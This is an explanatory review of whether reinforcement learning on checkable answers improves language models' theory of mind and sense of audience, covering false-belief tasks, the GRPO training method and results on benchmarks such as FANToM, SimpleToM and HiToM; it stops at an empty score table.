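# Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers give language models theory of mind and a sense of their audience?

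## What the question asks and what would answer it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have tested apes and young children for it since the late 1970s. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict what comes next in huge collections of text. The newest models are then trained further, mostly on mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training makes right answers more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A reasoning model is one that has had a lot of RLVR and writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

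Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) has made language models far better at mathematics and code. People disagree about whether it also makes them better at working out what other people know and at writing for their readers, partly because they are often asking different questions. The first is how well current models do on social tests. The second is whether RLVR is the reason for that performance, which can only be answered by comparing models trained with and without it. The third is whether models use these abilities when no question prompts them to, which high test scores alone can't show.

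### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them yields predictions about what others will do.

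Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach some bananas, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah was attributing to the actor a desire for the bananas and some knowledge of how to get them, but they conceded that this experiment could not settle whether she was. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would have done herself. Every test of a language model raises a similar doubt, because the test story, or one much like it, may have been in the model's training text.

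A better test needs a case in which someone's belief is false, so that a prediction from the facts alone gives the wrong answer. The false-belief task is such a test. Bloom and German (2000) trace the standard version to Wimmer and Perner, who devised a task for children in 1983, and to Baron-Cohen and colleagues, who simplified it in 1985 for children with autism. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to her own box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Leslie (2000) points out that the prediction takes account of Sally's desire for the marble as well as her belief about where it is.

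That question is first order: it concerns what one character believes about the world. A second-order question concerns what one character believes about another's belief. To get one, the story needs a twist, and *Normal Performance in Non-Visual Social Cognition Tasks in Women with Turner Syndrome* describes a common choice: the person who leaves peeks back and sees the move, and the person who moves the object does not notice. Applied to Sally and Anne, the twist gives these answers:

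| Question | Order of belief | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | Zero | The box |
| Where will Sally look for it? | First | The box, because she saw the move |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Second | The basket, because Anne does not know that Sally saw |

*Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* notes that in a story like this, the wrong answer to the second-order question is the right answer to both of the simpler ones. A child or a model that gives it may therefore have reported the plain facts, or may have reasoned correctly about one mind and stopped there. Higher orders are possible, though Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four steps of embedding are enough to make people uncomfortable.

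A correct answer may also reflect abilities other than theory of mind. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gives two criteria for a valid test: the mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and no process simpler than theory of mind should be able to produce the right answer. The second criterion is hard to meet. Bloom and German note that the Sally-Anne task is difficult even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, because the child still has to follow what two characters do. A model could therefore improve on the task merely by getting better at keeping track of a story. Testers add control questions, such as where the object was at the start, to identify test-takers who haven't followed the story. These questions help explain wrong answers but are much less useful for showing how a test-taker reached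 a right one.

### Audience modelling

The other ability is audience modelling, which means tracking what a particular reader or listener knows and needs, and shaping the message to fit. An engineer explaining a server failure to a colleague can just name the faulty component, but when writing to a customer, they have to start with whether any data is lost, and either explain the component or leave it out.

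A sense of audience draws on theory of mind, but a false-belief test does not measure it. In that test, the model is asked what a named person believes and can answer in one word. A writer has to infer what the reader knows without being asked, from thin evidence such as a job title or the phrasing of a request, and then use it to decide what to define, what to omit and what to put first. So a model can answer correctly that Sally will look in the basket and then explain a medical result to a frightened patient in the abbreviations of a hospital chart. A plain style is not sufficient evidence of the ability either, because a model that writes simply for everyone will suit beginners without having considered what any reader knows, and will bore specialists. A model shows a sense of audience only if its text changes from reader to reader in ways that suit each one.

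### How RLVR works

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model samples several answers, each with some working and a final number inside a marker. A short program extracts the number and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the answers that earned a 1 more probable, and the cycle repeats, often over the same questions many times. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's solution on known inputs. Lambert worked on the project that coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and he recalls that the group first chose "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". They dropped that name because a unit test can verify many different correct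 programs, with no single true answer to match.

In symbols, following Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, the training looks for weights θ that maximise the expected correctness of the answer:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^{*}\}\big]$$

Here x is the prompt, z the chain of thought, y the model's final answer, y* the known right answer, and π the model, treated as a probability distribution over texts. The bracketed expression is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Because z does not appear in the brackets, it affects the reward only by leading to a right or wrong answer. The score does not depend on whether a person could follow the chain of thought, and this affects how readable it is.

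To turn these ones and zeros into an update, many projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of its group. The score is the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of eight answers. If two of the eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. (*OR Else* (2026) notes that the figures vary slightly with the convention for the standard deviation;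 dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage, whether or not it belongs to a useful step.

The update then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

where ρ is the probability of an answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update, and the last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *OR Else* also reports a known flaw: standard GRPO can favour longer responses for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. A longer chain of thought after training is therefore weak evidence of more careful thinking.

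RLVR can improve a model's social reasoning only if the model sometimes answers its training prompts correctly. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, so training strongly reinforces rare successes. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

This is why researchers distinguish eliciting an ability from instilling it. Training elicits an ability when it makes a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes, and instils one when it adds an ability the model lacked. Lambert describes RLVR mostly as eliciting, because it turns behaviours that work only occasionally in the base model (the model after pretraining on text and before any later training) into robust ones. De Haan and colleagues go further and, based on earlier experiments, treat the base model's abilities as a ceiling on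 what RLVR can achieve. Researchers usually test for that ceiling with pass@k, which measures whether the base model solves a problem in at least one of many attempts. The zero-advantage argument does not prove the ceiling exists, because it covers only a single prompt at a single moment. Over thousands of updates, a habit learned on easy problems could let the model solve harder ones.

### What RLVR leaves out

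Two other methods of training usually accompany RLVR. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, with no reward signal. It can copy whatever the examples contain, including tact and a sense of what a beginner needs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. Scoring the response means judging its clarity and helpfulness, since there is no correct number to check it against. An explanation that confuses its reader should get a lower reward. RLHF therefore creates some pressure towards audience modelling, however crude, which RLVR on mathematics does not.

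Some papers use the term more loosely than this contrast suggests. *RLVER* (2025) trains a model for empathy with what it calls verifiable emotion rewards, which come from a simulated user. A simulated user's feelings may be sensible to train on, but they are a model's output, and nothing independent confirms them. Bhaskar and colleagues also use a model's output as the reward, scoring long chains of thought with a learned model of human preferences, but they call their method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. Here RLVR has its strict sense, in which the reward comes from a match with a known answer or from a test that a program can run, and not from a language model acting as judge.

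RLVR in the strict sense is not limited to mathematics. "Where will Sally look?" has a known answer, and *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) applies RLVR to questions of that type. But rewarding a model for correct answers about beliefs does not measure transfer from mathematics to social reasoning, where transfer means improvement on a kind of task that the training did not include. Measuring that requires rewarding the model for correct answers in mathematics and then testing it on questions about beliefs.

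### Why transfer is plausible, and why it may not happen

The case for transfer starts with the similarity between the tasks. A reader can solve the Sally-Anne story by tracking where the marble is and where Sally last saw it, updating the second only when Sally is in the room. Predicting what a program will print requires very similar tracking. DeepSeek's training set for its reasoning model R1 included problems of that sort, along with logic puzzles that require the solver to hold many constraints at once. RLVR also tends to produce habits that would help with social problems, such as considering an alternative and going back to check. A model that checks whether Sally saw the marble move has most of the answer to her story. Huang and colleagues focus on words like "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning, but they find that standard GRPO training tends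 to suppress the low-probability uses of such words.

The counterargument is that nothing in the reward depends on another mind. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77 whoever asks, so a model would earn the same reward on that problem whether or not it considered its reader. This argument is stronger for audience modelling than for false-belief questions, because bookkeeping might carry over to a story about a marble, but it is hard to see what part of a competition problem would teach a model that a patient does not know an abbreviation.

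Bhaskar and colleagues provide some evidence for a sceptical answer. They found that models trained for mathematics scored lower than ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of varied requests from real users, and concluded that skills from RLVR do not generalise to tasks like writing emails. The result is suggestive, but the models they compared had learned by reinforcement learning, by distillation (a form of SFT in which a model imitates the output of a stronger reasoning model), or by both. The comparison is therefore better evidence about training on mathematics than about RLVR itself.

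### What kinds of evidence could settle it

The best evidence comes from taking one base model, training it by RLVR on mathematics or code alone, and giving it the same social tests before and after. Any improvement must come from the training run, but it may not reflect better social reasoning. Base models are poor at answering questions in an orderly way, and almost any further training fixes that. Bhaskar and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored −87.6 on WildBench (the scale runs from −100 to 100) as a base model, and −4.8 after reinforcement learning without any chain of thought. Their reward came from a preference model rather than a checker, but the same caution applies to RLVR. A fair comparison has to either get the base model answering properly first, for instance by showing it a few worked examples, or include a second copy trained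 for the same length of time on something else.

This design also takes a lot of computing power. Huang and colleagues needed about 8,000 GPU-hours for each run on a model with 14 billion parameters, so most researchers who want a clean comparison will work with small models. A failure at that size may not hold for a much larger model. Projects that publish their intermediate models help, because outsiders can test what changed during training and when. Lambert singles out Olmo 3 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints and data from each stage of training.

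The next comparison is between released models with and without reasoning training. DeepSeek's R1 and its ordinary chat model V3 are the obvious pair because both were trained from the same base model. But R1 was trained on more than checkable answers, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of those answers. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), the reinforcement learning used about 80,000 prompts in mathematics, code, science and logic, and another 66,000 general prompts for which learned reward models scored the responses on helpfulness and harmlessness. The instructions for judging helpfulness said to favor a clarifying question over an answer based on assumptions when a request was ambiguous. R1 was also trained to imitate about 800,000 example answers, roughly 200,000 of them unrelated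 to reasoning tasks. DeepSeek shaped the chains of thought in that part of the data to begin with "who our users are" and what those users needed, including needs they had not stated.

That is direct instruction in audience modelling, and it came through SFT. So if R1 writes for its readers better than V3 does, the comparison can't show that RLVR caused the improvement. Comparing the base model with R1-Zero is a better test, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from that base without the imitation stage or the general prompts. Even that base was not a clean starting point, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

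A simpler comparison tests one model with its thinking mode on and then off. This setting controls whether the model writes a chain of thought. The weights are the same either way, so differences in size and training data can't affect the result. But the comparison can miss an effect of RLVR, because RLVR has already altered the weights that the model uses when it skips the chain of thought. If that improved the model's grasp of other minds, both settings benefit, and the difference between their scores doesn't measure the improvement. The comparison can also overstate the effect of RLVR. Older models that had never had RLVR sometimes did better on theory-of-mind tests when a prompt told them to think step by step, so a gain from thinking mode may only show that writing things down helps. Among the models that de Haan and colleagues tested, only Claude let them switch thinking off entirely,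 and they ask readers to treat their comparisons as behavioural because of the limits of the commercial interfaces.

Test scores from finished commercial models are the most plentiful evidence, but the weakest about cause. Two such models may differ in size, pretraining text, SFT, RLHF and the amount of RLVR, and their makers seldom disclose the details. Published tests can also leak into training data, which is why de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for part of their study. These scores are the right evidence for the separate question of how well current models do, and results from a small model trained on mathematics in a university laboratory are of little use there.

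Finding out whether a model uses theory of mind unprompted depends more on the design of the test than on which models are compared. If the only question is where Sally will look, even a perfect before-and-after experiment measures what a model does once it has been prompted to consider Sally's belief. To test unprompted use, a tester has to leave out the belief question and examine something that depends on the belief, such as a prediction of what Sally will do next, a move in a negotiation, or an explanation written for someone who was out of the room.

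## Frontier models on FANToM and SimpleToM

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest theory-of-mind scores for leading models. It reports September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HopToM, a set of stories whose questions nest up to five beliefs. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores yet for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest models of late 2026.

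The number of beliefs in a question turns out to be a poor guide to its difficulty. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" looks like a fourth-order question. But if all four people watched the cake's last move, and each knew the others were watching, the answer is simply where the cake is. In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions depend on a separate event for each nested belief. All 1,000 of HopToM's main questions do. The models had to write their own answers, and these are the percentages they got right with extended thinking off:

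| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Twenty people | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The people answered questions on only three stories and could not look back at the text, while the models had access to it throughout. The bottom row therefore shows that the questions are hard, but it cannot be used to rank people against models.

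Reasoning helped a great deal. At fourth order, the four models averaged 20.0% when they answered directly, 39.3% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, and 60.5% with extended thinking on. The direct-answer average includes stories told as dialogue, which the chain-of-thought average leaves out. So a prompt alone produced about half of the gain, although these models may have learned in training to use such prompts well.

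The answer format mattered even more for Claude Opus 5.5. On the same stories, it got 34.0% of the questions right when it had to write the answer and 92.4% when it could choose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed (55.4% written, 58.3% with options), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0% with options. Options can give a model cues and let it eliminate wrong answers.

### FANToM

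FANToM is an older and better-known test, and its designers had this problem of format in mind. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, used an early OpenAI model to generate 256 small-talk conversations in which people leave and come back. In one of them, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Then Kailey returns and joins in again. The model under test reads the whole exchange, including the part Kailey missed, and answers questions like these:

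| Question | Type | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Belief | She does not know the breed |
| Who can correctly answer "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | Answerability | Linda, David and Sally |
| Can David answer it correctly? | Answerability, yes or no | Yes |
| Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Information access | Linda, David and Sally |
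| Does Sally know this? | Information access, yes or no | Yes |

The belief question has a free-response version and a two-option version. The yes-or-no questions are asked once for each person in the conversation. Answerability takes one more step than information access, because the model has to work out the breed itself before identifying who knows it. Kim and colleagues also made sure that the wrong answer to the belief question shares more words with the conversation than the right one does, so a model that only matches words will answer "golden retriever".

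All these questions depend on who heard what. A model that knows Kailey was out of the room should get every one of them right, and a model that gets some right and others wrong may have succeeded for a bad reason. Kim and colleagues call this "illusory" theory of mind. To detect it, they report an "All" score, which gives credit for a set of questions only if every answer in it is correct. (This score leaves out the free-answer belief question; a stricter version includes it.)

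Graduate students scored 87.5 on this measure in 2023, and GPT-4 scored 12.3. In 2026 a researcher reran the test on newer models, using a sample of 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored above 60. The models have clearly improved, but they still appear to be well short of people.

Both comparisons are less exact than they appear. The rerun used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, to grade the answers, whereas Kim and colleagues had used text-matching rules and a measure of sentence similarity. Those rules can misjudge free-form answers, so some of the rise may come from better grading. GPT-4 also scored above 12.3 when prompted to think step by step. The June 2023 version reached 26.6 on the shorter form of the conversations, and the October version reached 14.8. Since newer models often reason before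 answering without being told to, 26.6 may be the fairer baseline.

The human score is even less certain. The students got 28 of 32 question sets entirely right, and sampling error alone would allow a true score anywhere from about 72 to 95 percent. They also answered only three questions per set, because Kim and colleagues thought it redundant to ask people the yes-or-no questions after they had listed who knew what. The models' "All" score depends on more answers. For the conversation about Linda's dog, which has four speakers, it depends on eleven: one multiple-choice belief question, two lists, and eight yes-or-no questions.

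That difference matters because small error rates add up. A model that got each of the eleven answers right 96.5% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get the whole set right only about 68% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.5's score. Real errors tend to cluster on the hard sets, so GPT-5.5's accuracy on single questions is probably somewhat lower than 96.5%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on elementary tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The five best models it tested got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but when they had to succeed on all sixteen attempts at a family of four similar prompts, the average fell to 85.8%. Counting mugs does not involve anyone's beliefs, so a gap between single answers and "All" may come from ordinary unreliability and does not by itself show that a model's theory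 of mind is illusory.

The pattern of errors is better evidence of a specific weakness. In 2023 the models did much better on belief questions with two options than on listing who knew the answer, even though both depend on knowing who heard the information. The rerun found the same gap in the 2026 models, while the students had scored almost equally on every question type. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a list with one name too many or too few counts as wrong, but the students met the same standard.

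The missing points in the rerun came from two kinds of mistake. In the first, the model assumed that everyone in a conversation knew what it knew. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel arrives only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 still treated Nathaniel as knowing about Ecuador, because Josue had told the group.

The other kind of mistake was excessive caution. In one conversation, Tatianna describes using her own hardships to help others, and Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash hears the exchange. GPT-5.5 still did not draw the obvious conclusion about what Cash now believed, because nobody had stated it. The same caution led models to leave names off their lists. Kim and colleagues found something similar in 2023. When models reasoned step by step, they included fewer people who had missed the information,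 but most models wrongly left out more people who had heard it.

Some answers marked wrong may be right. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, and later a woman named Nina comes in and says she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. The model was asked what Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she is unaware of it, since Nina was not there. The model answered that he believes she knows, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That reading is defensible, and arguably more perceptive than the answer key's. The odd switch of names probably comes from the model that generated the conversation. Kim and colleagues had people check the questions and removed about 8.6% of the sets as faulty, but evidently missed some.

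A reader of the rerun argued from this case that a wrong answer does not always mean the model lost track of somebody's beliefs. The answer key is based on who had access to what information, while the model may be tracking who people take each other to be, and both can be coherent accounts of the same conversation. The rerun's author agreed, and suggested that graders look at a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Nobody has counted how many of FANToM's sets have this problem. If even one in twenty did, a perfect reader would score about 95 on "All", and the best models would be closer to the ceiling than they appear.

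### A score of 90 from a different measure

Other reported FANToM scores are much higher. Wizwand's *Theory of Mind on FANToM*, a leaderboard that gathers results from many papers, lists GPT-5.4 at 90. If that score can be compared directly with the human score of 87.5, a model older than GPT-5.5 had already outperformed people on the benchmark.

The figure of 90 comes from *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026), a paper about training models to imitate human behaviour. The researchers set aside 18 FANToM conversations with 1,086 questions and tested each model on a sample of 100 questions. GPT-5.4 averaged 90 on individual questions, without having to get a whole set right. That average is compatible with an "All" score in the sixties, and it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would beat the students' "All" score. With 100 questions, the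 margin of error is about plus or minus six points.

The scores of smaller models show how easy it is to score well on this measure. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 78 before any special training and 95 after Sun and colleagues trained it on social tasks that included other FANToM conversations. The same leaderboard lists another 8-billion-parameter model at 0.2, presumably from a stricter measure in a different paper, so ranking the two together makes little sense.

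### SimpleToM

FANToM's questions all ask outright what somebody knows or believes. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, went on to test whether models use such knowledge when the question does not mention it. Their 1,147 stories have two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

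- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No. She can't see into the can.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (She will pay.)
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes, given what she knew.)

The stories avoid words like "see", "notice" and "believe", which might otherwise prompt a model to consider Mary's point of view. Gu and colleagues generated 3,600 stories with language models and kept only those that three human checkers approved in every respect. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. These are the scores of some of the 21 models they tested:

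| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

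GPT-4o almost always recognised that Mary did not know about the mold. But when asked whether characters like her had behaved reasonably, it gave the wrong answer in about 85% of the stories. That is far worse than guessing, so the model was consistently judging people by facts they did not know.

The reasoning models did better on average, especially at judging behaviour, but there was still a gap between knowing what people think and using that knowledge. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4.5-preview at predicting what people would do. Newer reasoning models did not always score higher. The finished version of o1 did much worse than o1-preview on both of the harder questions, and raising its reasoning effort added only about one point to each. GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison, dates from 2025, so its successors may well do better.

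One weakness of the design is that the right answers are always "not aware" and "reasonable", because in every story the person is unaware of the problem and acts accordingly. A model inclined to say that people don't know things would do well on the first question without understanding Mary's situation, and a model inclined to judge people harshly would do badly on the last. Some readers might also take "Was that reasonable?" to be about the purchase itself, since buying moldy food is a bad outcome regardless of who is to blame.

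An experiment with reminders suggests that neither problem explains the whole gap. Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer to the first question back into the prompt before asking the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. It could apply the intended meaning of "reasonable" and had the information it needed, but it had not combined the two without the reminder. GPT-4o improved less, to 82.8% and 42.2%.

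Telling the models to think step by step was less effective than reminding them. GPT-4o's score on behaviour rose to 62.8%, and Llama-3.1-405B's did not improve. One of GPT-4o's chains of thought shows why. In the story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it, and her neighbour sees her pass. The model had to predict whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep a safe distance and call animal control. Its chain of thought discussed the danger of a bite at length and concluded that the neighbour would keep away, but never mentioned that the neighbour could not see the snake.

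Performance also depended on the topic. When the stories concerned healthcare products, models predicted behaviour almost as well as they inferred awareness. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert about health and drugs. If so, some of the differences in SimpleToM scores come from training unrelated to checkable answers.

A related mistake persists in models from 2026. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models can tell when a person has good enough evidence to change their mind. For example, Noor believes that a cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if she tastes almond in the foam, but not merely because a carton of almond milk is standing nearby. Models often predicted that she would change her mind in both cases, because they treated a striking detail in the text as enough to convince her.

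The test covered about 17 models from several years, most of them open-weight, and none of the leading commercial systems of autumn 2026. MiniMax-M2.5 scored highest on whether a belief should change, with 86.1%, and the best score on what the person should now believe was Kimi-K2-Thinking's 75.4%. Three computer science students scored about 94% on both, though three people are too few for a reliable human average. The answer key is also strict, since a carton on the counter might reasonably make Noor less sure even if it should not change her mind. But the models err in the same direction as in SimpleToM, answering from what is salient to them rather than from what the character has reason to think.

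### Whether the answers come from one model of the mind

People predict what Mary will do using a rough causal model in which she wants chips and thinks these are fine, so she will buy them. The same model should let them infer what someone thinks from what she does. If a shopper looks at a can and puts it back, she probably noticed something wrong. A system that predicts behaviour correctly but then makes an incompatible inference from that behaviour doesn't have a single model of how minds work, however well it does on either task alone.

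In February 2026, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this kind of coherence in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. GPT-4o's account of what beliefs and desires lead to did not need to match people's, as long as GPT-4o applied it consistently and in more than one setting. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed another with the same logical structure. Its predictions of people's actions also fitted poorly with the mental states it inferred from those actions. They conclude that its social skill does not come from a consistent, general theory of mind.

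This standard is more demanding than a benchmark score, and it is useful because it shows that a language model can match people on a familiar test without having the underlying model of behaviour that the test is supposed to detect. That is a reason to be careful with every score in this section.

But GPT-4o is a chat model from 2024, not a reasoning model, so its failure provides a baseline but doesn't show whether RLVR produces a coherent theory of mind. It would be interesting if a reasoning model's predictions agreed with its inferences on the same two tasks, but we still wouldn't know which part of its training was responsible.

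In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) intervened on the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, another model without reasoning training, while it solved false-belief tasks. They repeated some of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B. They found that one group of components in the middle layers detects when a representation no longer matches the world, and another group in later layers retrieves the answer.

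The model uses the same two groups for questions that aren't about anyone's beliefs, such as where a chair appears in a photograph taken before the chair was moved. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief about her marble. The model also uses these groups on tasks that contain no natural language.

If the same mechanism handles both false beliefs and photographs, passing a false-belief test is weaker evidence of a specifically social ability. A shared mechanism also makes transfer from RLVR to this kind of test more plausible, since training on code could well strengthen a general mechanism for noticing what is out of date. Such training would be much less likely to teach a model to judge Mary fairly, because GPT-4o already identified her information as incomplete and erred in the later judgment. Sahin and colleagues did not test the effect of training on code, so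 this is conjecture.

### What the rise since 2023 can't show

The rise on FANToM from 12.3 to 67.4 coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but RLVR may not be the cause. GPT-5.5 also differs from the GPT-4 of 2023 in size, data and every other stage of training, and it may have seen FANToM's conversations, which have been public since October 2023.

Scores can rise this far without RLVR. In 2023, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL, a small open model, to imitate correct answers on part of FANToM, then tested it on conversations about other topics. It scored 53.7 on "All", about twice GPT-4's best result with a chain of thought.

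## Nine models compared on three theory-of-mind tests

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. They paired each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family, released at about the same time, which removes many of the differences that confuse a comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-4. The researchers found no consistent advantage for the reasoning models and concluded that progress in mathematics and code does not fully carry over to social reasoning.

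The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with thinking mode on. The others were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and the same two Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. None of them is newer than 2025.

### The three tests

**HiToM.** *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to generate long variants of the Sally-Anne story. In one of them, William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah are in a hall where a carrot is in a red basket. William, Jack and Charlotte leave in that order. Noah moves the carrot to a green envelope and leaves, and then Hannah moves it back to the basket and leaves. Later they all meet in a waiting room. Charlotte announces that the carrot is in the green envelope, and Hannah privately tells Charlotte that it is in a blue container. The model has to say where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks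 the carrot is.

The prompt includes the rules needed to answer. Characters tend to lie, but each trusts anyone who left the room after them, and everyone knows the order in which people left. William left before Charlotte, so he believes her announcement. The others also heard it and can infer that he believes it, so the answer is the green envelope. Hannah's private remark affects where Charlotte thinks the carrot is, but not what she thinks about William. The model chooses from fifteen containers, so random guessing would be correct about 6.7% of the time.

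**ToMATO.** Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-70B play both characters in a conversation. Before each line, the model wrote down the speaker's thought, which the other character could not see. In one conversation, Ethan's restaurant is doing badly and he reluctantly lets his friend Liam look at his finances. The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels at that moment. The four options are concern with some worry about getting involved, determination, concern mixed with annoyance that Ethan did not come sooner, and warmth.

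The right answer is concern mixed with annoyance, because that is what the model playing Ethan wrote before the line. The wrong options are thoughts it wrote at other points in the conversation. Human checkers and GPT-4o mini screened the questions, and people scored 87.3%. Even so, a reader who understood both men could choose concern with some worry.

**ToMBench.** Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote the 2,860 questions in *ToMBench* by hand in Chinese and translated them with GPT-4. The questions cover eight kinds of task from psychology, including false beliefs, hints and faux pas. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The model must first say what Mike probably feels. It is then told that he feels guilty, not proud, and must choose the reason. The best option is that his brother has no free time because he works so hard to pay for Mike's lessons. Twenty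 graduate students scored about 85% on the Chinese version.

### The scores

These are the percentages of questions that each pair answered correctly, with the non-reasoning model first:

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
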